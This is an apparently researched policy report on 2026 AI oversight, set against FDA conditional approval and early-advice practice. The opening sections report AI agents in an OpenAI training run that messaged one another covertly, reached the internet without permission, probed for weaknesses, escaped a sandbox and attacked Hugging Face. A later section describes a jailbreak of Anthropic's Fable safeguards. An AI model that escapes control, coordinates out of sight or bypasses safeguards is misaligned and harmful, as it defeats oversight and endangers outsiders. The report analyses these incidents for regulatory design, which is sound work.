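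The first signs had appeared about two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By late May, an internal team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. The managers handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know what these signs meant. OpenAI closed some of the weaknesses and resumed the tests, but by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later concluded its training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for weaknesses.

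A release gate would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model and so would never have submitted it. More demanding tests before release might make such incidents more likely, because testers have to remove some of a model's safeguards to find out how much harm it can do. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of that kind.

Supporters of supervision can argue that an official with access to OpenAI's training records would have had about six weeks to act between the late-May observations and the break-in. This is plausible but far from certain, because OpenAI's own staff saw some of the evidence and did not stop the tests. An outsider might have been more suspicious, or might have had even more trouble finding a few odd messages in a huge number of records.

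The attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious, but other models have also escaped their developers' control before release. A day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, it said that, in a separate case, it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour by agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

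Drug regulators can wait until late in development partly because an unreleased drug is fairly harmless. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned compound can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will take and misuse it, whereas thieves can copy a model's weights. The events of July showed that an unreleased model can also attack outsiders without anyone stealing it, a danger that has no parallel in medicine.

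### Gates before training and internal use

Supporters of validation can reply that release need not be the only checkpoint. Even drug companies have to give the FDA a chance to object before the first human trial. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, for some later modifications, or for running a large data centre where companies train and store these models. *Certified Safe* describes a procedure that requires approval before training, and Amodei's plan now covers risky training as well as release.

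| Where a gate could stand | What officials could examine | Whether it could have helped in July |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Plans, forecasts and security | Perhaps, by requiring better isolation |
| Before internal use or a risky test | A working model, its training records and the barriers around it | Yes, if officials had known about the signs in May |
| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | No, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model |
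| Before a major update | The changed model | No |

Requiring a regulator's permission before risky tests seems most useful against an incident like this one. After the security failure in early July, officials could have refused to let the tests resume until OpenAI explained what its agents had been doing. But they would have had good grounds to refuse only if somebody had told them about the messages in May, and a regulator involved only when a company applies for permission might never hear about such messages.

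By proposing these earlier gates, supporters of validation accept most of developmental supervision. Before training there is no model to test, so officials have to judge the company's plans, security and past conduct, much as the FDA tried to do in Pre-Cert. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they cannot easily see when its engineers start using one or when a training run goes wrong. A regulator with internal gates therefore needs inspectors or regular reports, and it has to revise its requirements as new models fail in new ways.

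They do not have to give up the power to refuse. A supervisor who noticed the messages in May but could only give advice might have been unable to stop the tests. Requiring approval also makes the company wait when officials are slow or unsure.

Making developers wait before every experiment would delay a lot of research. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June alone, and most experiments of this kind probably endanger nobody. A delay of a few days is easier to justify when a company wants to remove the safeguards from a model that is good at hacking and run many copies of it. Lawmakers should therefore decide which activities need early checks based on how dangerous they are, whether or not the company intends to sell the model.

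## How the US government reviewed AI models before release in 2026

While OpenAI was testing the research model that broke into Hugging Face, the US government was deciding when the public could use GPT-5.6, the company's newest product. In June, the government had also forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. Officials had published no criteria for these decisions, so companies could not know beforehand what result would stop a release.

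### What the June order set up

In early May, the White House was considering giving the government a formal role in vetting all new models before companies could sell them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get only an early look at new models, with no power to block them. The order was delayed for weeks by arguments over how strict and how compulsory the programme should be (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Under the original draft, the government would have requested access up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Politico. President Trump signed a version on 2 June that reduced this to up to 30 days.

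Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. They had to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold score. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model".

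The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a company ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days run before the release to those partners, who might be banks or power companies, not before the public release. The same section says it does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

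Suppose the threshold is 60 successful practice attacks out of 100, and Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, succeeds in 70. The NSA director designates Heron, and its developer hands it over. Officials then get around its safeguards in an afternoon. The order has no rule for what should happen next. Its threshold determines which models officials examine, but the order contains no standard for deciding which of those models are safe to release. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon would not qualify for review.

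### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

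Researchers at Amazon then reported a narrower way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Within about a day, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

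Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the method to be asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. Rasser noted in July that there was no public written record of the government's side, so outsiders could not compare the two sides.

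It is therefore unclear which standard Fable failed. If officials meant that no bypass is acceptable, they would have to stop nearly every release, because Anthropic doubts any developer can yet prevent every bypass. If they meant that a bypass must not give attackers an ability they can't get elsewhere, then by Anthropic's account Fable passed.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards,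 quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the shutdown probably did little for safety.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The June order barred the use of its own provisions to create a licence, but it did not limit the government's other legal powers. Lutnick used export law, and lawyers disagree about whether that law covers a foreigner using a model on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the directive in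 court on 23 June.

### The request to OpenAI

In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI said it had agreed voluntarily. But Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without approval, and the government had shut down a rival's product two weeks earlier.

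On 26 June OpenAI released the model to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company sent officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The strongest version, Sol, was below OpenAI's own critical level for hacking because it had found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one. DW reported that the White House cleared the full launch after technical tests and talks with the company. OpenAI scheduled the launch for 9 July.

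| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export controls | A request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated concern | A way round the safeguards | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Access during the restriction | None | About 20 approved organisations |
| Wait for general access | 18 days of controls | About two weeks |

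The waits were similar, but the harm to customers differed because Anthropic's customers lost a model they were already using, while OpenAI's waited for one they had never used. Legion told the court that losing it threatened its survival as a business. This is good evidence of lock-in and a strong argument for making the decision before release.

Even a well-timed release decision would not have revealed what was happening inside OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and Sol itself took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

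### The framework nobody outside could read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with invited companies the next day but did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

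People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Several officials conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

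Because of that preference, officials will test a nearly finished system and learn little about how the company trained it. Of the reported terms, only the limits on employees cover internal use, and they take effect when engineers may already have used the model for months.

The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Review before release is most valuable for such models because a company cannot recall them once they are out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Chinese companies would probably not have joined a voluntary American review anyway, but the framework could have included American developers of open models.

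Nolan reports that some of these developers see the exclusion as a disadvantage because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A start-up that officials did not brief can't tell whether to allow 30 days for a review of a model that is good at hacking. Semafor reports concern in the industry that such firms may stay out because they know too little about the process. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

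### The argument over an informal gate

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI but thinks informal government review may be worse. If Congress created an approval process, officials would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, and the law would list their powers. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over a penalty that nobody in the industry had expected.

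This is a strong argument about procedure, but Cato goes further and says companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic's case is poor evidence for that claim, because the company had let the government test Fable before launch. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily, which is more consistent with retaliation. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. None of this proves retaliation, but without a published standard the government can't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

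The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. If 20 of the benchmark's 100 tasks were broken and impossible to complete, a model that completed 55 of the other 80 would score only 55, despite succeeding on 69 per cent of the working tasks. It would avoid review if the threshold were 60. An outside expert who could see the tasks might notice the broken ones.

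The FDA also writes standards and applies them, but it publishes most of its standards, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff already do classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on government contracts, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The Federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would not require revealing secrets.

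The administration has said little in its own defence, but there is a reasonable case for some secrecy and discretion. Publishing the hacking tasks would help developers train for the test and might show attackers which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Officials also had to respond to new AI abilities within weeks, while an ordinary federal rule takes years. Matthew Ferren wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the order was a good start but needed more robust policy behind it.

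These arguments justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not who makes the decision, how long it may take, what kind of finding can delay a release, or how a company can appeal. Officials can publish these rules and still change them when a new danger appears.

### What published criteria would have changed

A published rule could have allowed officials to withdraw a model only if a bypass gave attackers an ability that no other available model offered. Officials could then have tested Amazon's technique on Fable and several older models within days. Fable would have stayed on sale if Anthropic's account is right. If the technique had given attackers a new ability, the government could have withdrawn the model just as fast and explained why.

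Most of the damage in June therefore came from the lack of a standard or any milder remedy, such as requiring a fix while the model stayed available. Both faults are specific to this review process. Unlike a regulator under approval regulation, the government announced a decision about Fable without saying which experiments would have satisfied it, so the episode is weak evidence against a well-designed licence.

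But published criteria would not have prevented every problem. A new bypass caused alarm three days after release, despite thousands of hours of testing. Any licensing agency will face similar surprises and will need a procedure for judging them, with remedies in proportion to the danger.

Anthropic has started drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Regulators could use the scale, but they should decide for themselves which scores trigger action, because every company drafting it sells models.

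## What drug regulators gained from early advice and conditional approval

When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June, the company could not tell which experiment would have satisfied officials. A drug company can ask its regulator that question and get advice while it is still planning its trials, years before it applies to sell the drug. For serious diseases, regulators may also approve a drug provisionally and ask for the rest of the evidence later. Drug regulation therefore already mixes validation with developmental supervision, and researchers have spent decades measuring the results.

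### Advice while a drug is in development

In the United States, a company can meet the FDA before its first human trial and again after Phase 2. At the later meeting, they discuss which patients the Phase 3 trials should enrol, what the drug should be compared with and which result would count as success. Since 2012, a company whose early results suggest a large improvement on existing treatments can also apply for "breakthrough therapy" designation, which brings more intensive advice and the attention of senior officials. The company must still apply for approval, which the agency can refuse.

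The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has offered scientific advice since 1996. The advice is voluntary and non-binding, as *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* explains. If a company planned to test an arthritis drug against a placebo for 12 weeks, officials might advise comparing it with an existing treatment instead, because good ones are available, and running the trial for a year, because patients will take the drug for much longer than 12 weeks. In 2016, 56 per cent of requests for advice concerned drugs in Phase 3 and 27 per cent concerned drugs in Phase 2, according to EMA's *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (2017).

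Early advice is a mild form of co-development, because officials help shape the tests, though not the drug. The committee that gives the advice also judges the finished application.

From 2014 to 2016 the EMA tried a more ambitious arrangement called adaptive pathways. A company would seek approval for a small group of patients, then widen the approval as evidence came in, including some from ordinary medical practice. The early discussions included patients' representatives and the bodies that decide which drugs health systems will buy. Critics feared that weaker evidence would replace randomised trials. The pilot could not settle that dispute because it dealt with development plans and did not compare patient outcomes.

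### Whether the advice works

European regulators decided 188 drug applications between 2004 and 2007 and approved 137 of them. In 59 cases, the company had received advice from the regulators on at least one of three important trial choices: the main outcome, the comparison treatment and the statistical method. Receiving advice made no measurable difference to the chance of approval, but applications that followed it were much more likely to be approved. Odds ratios published in 2010 imply that the regulators approved 38 of the 39 applications that followed their advice, 6 of the 20 that departed from it, and 93 of the 129 whose companies had received none.

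This pattern could arise even if the advice were useless. Imagine 100 strong drugs, of which regulators approve 90 per cent, and 100 weak ones, of which they approve 40 per cent. Companies with strong drugs are confident enough to accept a tougher trial, so 80 of them follow the advice, compared with 20 of the companies with weak drugs. Regulators then approve 80 per cent of the applications that followed the advice (72 strong drugs and 8 weak ones) and 50 per cent of the others (18 strong and 32 weak). The approval rates differ by 30 percentage points even though the advice did not change any drug's chance of approval.

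Money and experience could also raise a company's chance of approval. Small companies followed the advice in 25 per cent of cases, medium-sized ones in 60 per cent and large ones in 84 per cent, and large companies also won approval more often. An early version of EMA's analysis tried to separate these influences by including company size and a score for the clinical evidence. Applications that followed the advice still had almost ten times the odds of success, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 78, so the true effect could be very small or enormous. Approval is also the agency's own decision, so these figures don't measure whether patients got better drugs.

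A later analysis, *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (2015), is more useful because it starts with the plans companies first submitted. It covers 118 applications from 2008 to 2012. Officials considered 79 of the original trial designs unacceptable. Companies corrected 50 of these, and 43 of those drugs won approval, compared with 12 of the 29 whose designs were left uncorrected. Applications that complied with the advice took an average of 367 days to review, against 428 for the rest, and drew about half as many major objections.

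Companies again chose whether to comply, so the difference in approvals proves little. But the advisers found faults in two-thirds of the designs, often before patients had enrolled in the main trials. Otherwise, some companies would have learned of the faults only after spending years on a trial that could not answer the agency's question.

An AI developer can usually repeat a failed hacking test within days, so early advice about such tests helps it less than early advice about evidence that nobody can recreate later. For example, if officials want to know when a model began to cheat during training, they need to ask the company before training starts to keep the checkpoints and logs.

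There is less evidence on the American breakthrough designation. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked at how long provisionally approved cancer treatments took to get regular approval. The median was 2.3 years for those with the designation and 2.6 for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a weak test of the advice, since the designation is mainly meant to speed up the work before a drug first goes on sale.

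### How conditional approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the HIV/AIDS crisis. Patients were dying while they waited for trials that measured survival. But doctors could count CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and see within months whether a drug was helping to preserve them.

To qualify, a drug must treat a serious disease that existing treatments do not handle well, and the FDA must judge that its effect on the surrogate endpoint is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. If the confirmatory trial satisfies the FDA, the agency converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the agency can remove the use from the drug's label.

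An approval covers a particular use of a drug, such as treating one kind of cancer after two other treatments have failed. The same drug can therefore hold a regular approval for one cancer and a provisional approval for another. Most studies of the system count uses rather than drugs.

The European Union introduced its own version, conditional marketing authorisation, in 2006. To grant it, officials must conclude that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, that the company will probably be able to supply the remaining evidence, that the drug meets an unmet need, and that having it now is worth the added uncertainty. The authorisation lasts one year and the company has to renew it, so officials must revisit their decision annually. In the United States, a drug with accelerated approval formally counts as fully approved from the start, as *Assessment of Coverage in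 England of Cancer Drugs* points out, so officials have to take the initiative to end the approval.

Surrogates save time because tumours respond to treatment long before enough patients have died to compare survival. They can also mislead. A tumour may shrink for a few months and then start growing again in a form that resists treatment. The drug may shrink tumours in a minority of patients while its side effects shorten the lives of others. Existing treatments may also shrink tumours just as well, which a trial that gives everyone the new drug can't show.

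### One drug and two cancers

Sacituzumab govitecan, sold as Trodelvy, carries a chemotherapy drug directly into cancer cells. In April 2020 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for patients with triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form of the disease, that had spread and who had already had at least two treatments. The evidence came from 108 patients, all of whom received the drug. Tumours shrank by at least 30 per cent in a third of them, and the response lasted 7.7 months on average, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Sacituzumab Govitecan Approved for Metastatic Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (2020).

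The confirmatory trial was already far advanced. It randomly assigned 529 patients to Trodelvy or to a chemotherapy drug chosen by their doctor. When the FDA (2021) granted regular approval in April 2021, it reported median survival of 11.8 months with Trodelvy and 6.9 months with chemotherapy. The provisional approval had made the drug available almost a year earlier. That was a large gain, because more than half of the patients who had to wait on chemotherapy would have died first.

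In the same month, the FDA gave Trodelvy accelerated approval for advanced bladder cancer and related cancers of the urinary tract, again based on a trial with no control group. Tumours responded in 27.7 per cent of 112 patients, according to Gilead (2021), which had bought the drug's developer.

This time the confirmatory trial failed. *Current Landscape and Evolving Role of Targeted Agents in Urothelial Carcinoma* reports that it randomly assigned 711 patients. Tumours shrank in 23 per cent of those on Trodelvy and 14 per cent of those on chemotherapy, but survival did not improve significantly. *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma* suggests that side effects may be part of the reason. More patients on Trodelvy died with dangerously low white blood cell counts, most of them in the first month, and only 21 per cent had received preventive treatment for this. Gilead (2024)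 announced in October that it would withdraw the drug for this use.

The two first trials, which had no control groups, gave officials little reason to expect such different outcomes. Tumour shrinkage was a more informative surrogate when researchers could compare it with the results of ordinary treatment. In the controlled breast cancer trial, among patients whose cancer had not reached the brain, tumours shrank in 35 per cent of those on Trodelvy and 5 per cent of those on chemotherapy, as Jaber (2021) reports in *Sacituzumab Govitecan Earns Full Approval for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*. This 30-point gap was more than three times the gap in the bladder cancer trial.

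### How often later trials found a benefit

In 2018, FDA researchers judged that accelerated approval for cancer drugs was working well because later trials had confirmed a clinical benefit for 55 per cent of uses. Bishal Gyawali, a cancer specialist then at Harvard, and his colleagues examined what those trials had measured for 93 cancer uses approved between 1992 and May 2017. The trials showed longer survival for only 20 per cent of these uses, according to Brennan (2019) in *FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway*. For another 21 per cent, they showed improvement in a different surrogate measure from the one used for the first approval, and for 20 per cent they showed improvement in the same one.

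Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as confirming a benefit. In an interview, *Only 1 in 5 Cancer Drugs Receiving FDA Accelerated Approval* (2019), Gyawali objected that many confirmatory trials had confirmed only an effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage. If tumour shrinkage leaves enough doubt to justify a second trial, measuring it again does little to remove that doubt.

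The FDA's approach has some justification. Survival data can understate a drug's effect when patients in the control group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows, or when later treatments also prolong life. Some drugs also help people feel better without extending their lives. Edward Cliff, a cancer researcher at Harvard, thinks survival should matter most in highly lethal cancers, while trials in slower ones should also collect good data on quality of life, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

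*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 129 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. It follows the 46 oldest for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43 per cent) and neither for 19. Results for the other 7 were not yet available.

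Regulators did learn from conditional approval, since trials gave some answer for 39 of the 46 uses. But the FDA's decisions did not always match the trial results. The agency converted 29 approvals to regular ones. RAPS reports that 14 of these were for uses with longer survival, 6 for uses with better quality of life only, and 9 for uses with neither.

The trials also often tested a different use of the drug from the one that officials had provisionally approved. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues found by 2023, 30 were for a different use, often an earlier stage of treatment. A company might win provisional approval for patients who had run out of options and then test the drug in newly diagnosed patients. A good result would help newly diagnosed patients, but doctors would be less sure how well the drug works for the original group.

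Newer studies give similar figures for survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 cancer drug uses approved between 2012 and 2020. Randomised trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them by November 2024. Tibau and colleagues looked only at uses that had received regular approval by August 2024, and found longer survival for 34 of 102.

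| Study | Cancer uses counted | Share with longer survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gyawali and colleagues | 93, approved 1992–2017 | 20% |
| Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff | 46, approved 2013–2017 | 30% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, approved 2012–2020 | 30% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 102, all later converted to regular approval | 33% |

These results agree more closely than the headlines about them suggest, because the 43 per cent in Liu's study includes uses that improved only quality of life. Gyawali's lower figure partly reflects recent approvals whose trials had not finished. Tibau's figure should be the highest because it leaves out the 30 uses that companies had withdrawn.

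The FDA could have made good decisions despite a low success rate. Suppose a drug has a 30 per cent chance of adding ten months to a patient's life and a 70 per cent chance of adding nothing. It adds three months on average, and a dying patient with no good alternative might reasonably take it. Whether the system is worthwhile depends on how much the successful drugs help, how many people benefit from them early, and how much the failures harm everyone else.

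### What patients gained from the extra time

Tibau and colleagues found that the median time from accelerated to regular approval was 3.1 years, which is a rough measure of how much earlier patients could get a drug. It probably overstates the gain somewhat, because companies might have finished their larger trials sooner if they could not have sold the drug in the meantime.

The gain was also smaller for the drugs that helped most, because the evidence for them arrived soonest. Uses that lengthened survival moved to regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Patients therefore spent longer taking the less useful drugs on a provisional basis. In Naci's study, breast cancer drugs with a survival benefit stayed provisional for 16 months on average, compared with 36 months for those without one.

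Naci and colleagues combined the trial results with insurance records to estimate the total effect on people in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and either a final decision or the end of 2020. By the end of 2022, early access had given them about 76,000 additional years of life, an average of about five months per person, but few patients gained close to the average. Three of the 90 uses, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68 per cent of the gain. Forty-one produced none, and four seem to have shortened lives.

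The extra spending came to $20.1 billion, or more than $250,000 for each year of life gained. American analysts often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as good value. The cost per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer. These estimates leave out side effects, which would make the failures look worse, and any improvement in quality of life, which would make some of them look better. They also count any advantage in survival as a gain, even one that could be due to chance.

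Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, which the drug industry paid for, gives a much larger estimate of about 263,000 years of life gained for nearly a million American patients between 2006 and 2022. Naci and colleagues object that this study excluded 47 per cent of the eligible uses and relied partly on trials without random assignment. Its total is larger mainly because it covers many more people. The average gain is slightly over three months per patient, which is less than Naci's average.

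Both estimates suggest that early access improved survival on balance. The case for early access rests on a few outstanding drugs. Imatinib, a treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia, was so effective that even Gyawali and colleagues accept it did not need a trial showing longer survival. A regulator that refused every drug without survival data would have avoided approving many disappointing drugs, but it would also have delayed imatinib and the melanoma drug nivolumab.

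### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

An AI benchmark works much like a surrogate endpoint. Officials measure whether a model can break into a practice network as a proxy for whether criminals will use it to break into hospitals. They also measure how long safeguards hold against paid testers as a proxy for whether they will stop a terrorist.

Researchers validate a surrogate by collecting many trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome. If drugs with larger effects on tumours also have larger effects on survival, the surrogate is useful. Naci and colleagues note that this association is only weak to moderate in cancer, and Trodelvy's record shows that it can differ between cancers even for the same drug.

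AI researchers could attempt something similar for common harms, for example by comparing the security scores of successive models with the number of serious flaws later found in code those models wrote. They can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because they have no outcomes to compare with the scores. A benchmark for help with biological weapons therefore has less evidence behind it than tumour shrinkage had when the FDA first accepted it. Cancer doctors had at least seen many patients' tumours shrink and knew how long those patients lived.

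The drug record suggests that the evidence used to confirm a provisional AI release should measure something closer to the real outcome than the first test did. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, receives a six-month release because it scores poorly on practice break-ins. Repeating that test after six months would be like confirming a cancer drug by measuring tumours again. Officials would learn more from customers' attempts to misuse Heron, incident reports, and attacks on the systems that hospitals and banks had built with it.

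That evidence would also have to arrive quickly. Regular approval took about three years for the typical cancer drug, and patients were still taking the same molecule at the end of that time. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less than eleven weeks. Even a one-year confirmatory study would usually end after most customers had stopped using the model.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The confirmatory trials of Trodelvy were informative because a control group showed what would have happened without the drug. AI developers can sometimes use control groups too. A hospital could give Heron to half its wards, chosen at random, and compare their prescribing errors with those in the other wards.

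This comparison does not work when the harm spreads. If half of a region's companies can use Heron and a criminal at one of them uses it to write a self-copying virus, the virus will attack both halves. Comparing the groups would show no difference, although the model had harmed both. Officials could compare the months before and after release, but attackers' other tools and the companies' defences would have changed too.

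Even if every incident is recorded, a limited release can miss rare harms. Suppose officials release Heron to 300 customers for six months and none of them causes a disaster. If each customer had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰). The trial therefore can't confidently rule out a risk of nearly 1 per cent per customer, which would be intolerable for a product with a million customers. Drug trials also miss rare side effects, but each case usually harms one patient, so doctors can notice a pattern before many more people suffer, whereas the first case involving AI could be a catastrophe.

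The ethical argument for accelerated approval also depends on who bears the risk. A woman with advanced breast cancer may choose a drug with uncertain effects because the alternative is probably death within months. She takes most of the risk and receives most of the benefit. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses that organisations often use AI systems on other people. A bank may save money by letting Heron assess loans, while applicants are harmed by its mistakes. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with Heron may never have heard of it, and nobody asked them whether faster access was worth the risk.

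The same AI Now report argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to whether AI systems deliver their promised benefits. Conditional approval makes that question hard to avoid, because officials accept uncertainty about a drug only when it meets an urgent need among patients. A developer asking for provisional release of an AI system should have to identify a similar need. Anthropic could reasonably claim one for its release of Mythos to selected partners for defensive work, since those partners may have to find flaws before attackers do. The case for a slightly better general assistant would be much weaker.

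Conditional release makes most sense for uses where mistakes show up quickly, mainly affect people who agreed to take part, and stop when the developer switches off access. Hospital software that drafts notes for a doctor to check could meet those conditions. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon does not, so officials should ask for the evidence before release, even if the developer has a good plan to collect it afterwards.

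## Late trials and provisional approvals that became permanent

A plan to collect evidence after release has little value unless the developer carries it out and officials act on the result. Drug companies have been promising the FDA such evidence since 1992. They eventually finish most of the promised trials, but often late, and officials have sometimes taken years to remove a drug after its trial failed.

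### How many trials run late

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers the 278 applications that the FDA's main drug centre granted accelerated approval between 1992 and the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

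Most of the 104 trials had not reached their deadlines, so that figure overstates the problem. The figure of 35 understates it because it leaves out trials that finished late. Anjali Deshmukh, a law professor at Georgia State University, and her colleagues included those trials when they followed 177 trials for uses approved between 2012 and July 2021. They found that 54 per cent missed their deadlines, as Eglovitch reported in *Study* (2023). Among trials for uses other than cancer, 93 per cent did. Companies had reported a delay before the deadline for only 8 per cent of the late trials.

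Some of the deadlines were also long. The FDA allowed more than five years for 34 per cent of the confirmatory trials for cancer drugs approved on trials without a control group, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. A company with such a deadline can sell its drug on provisional evidence for more than five years without being late.

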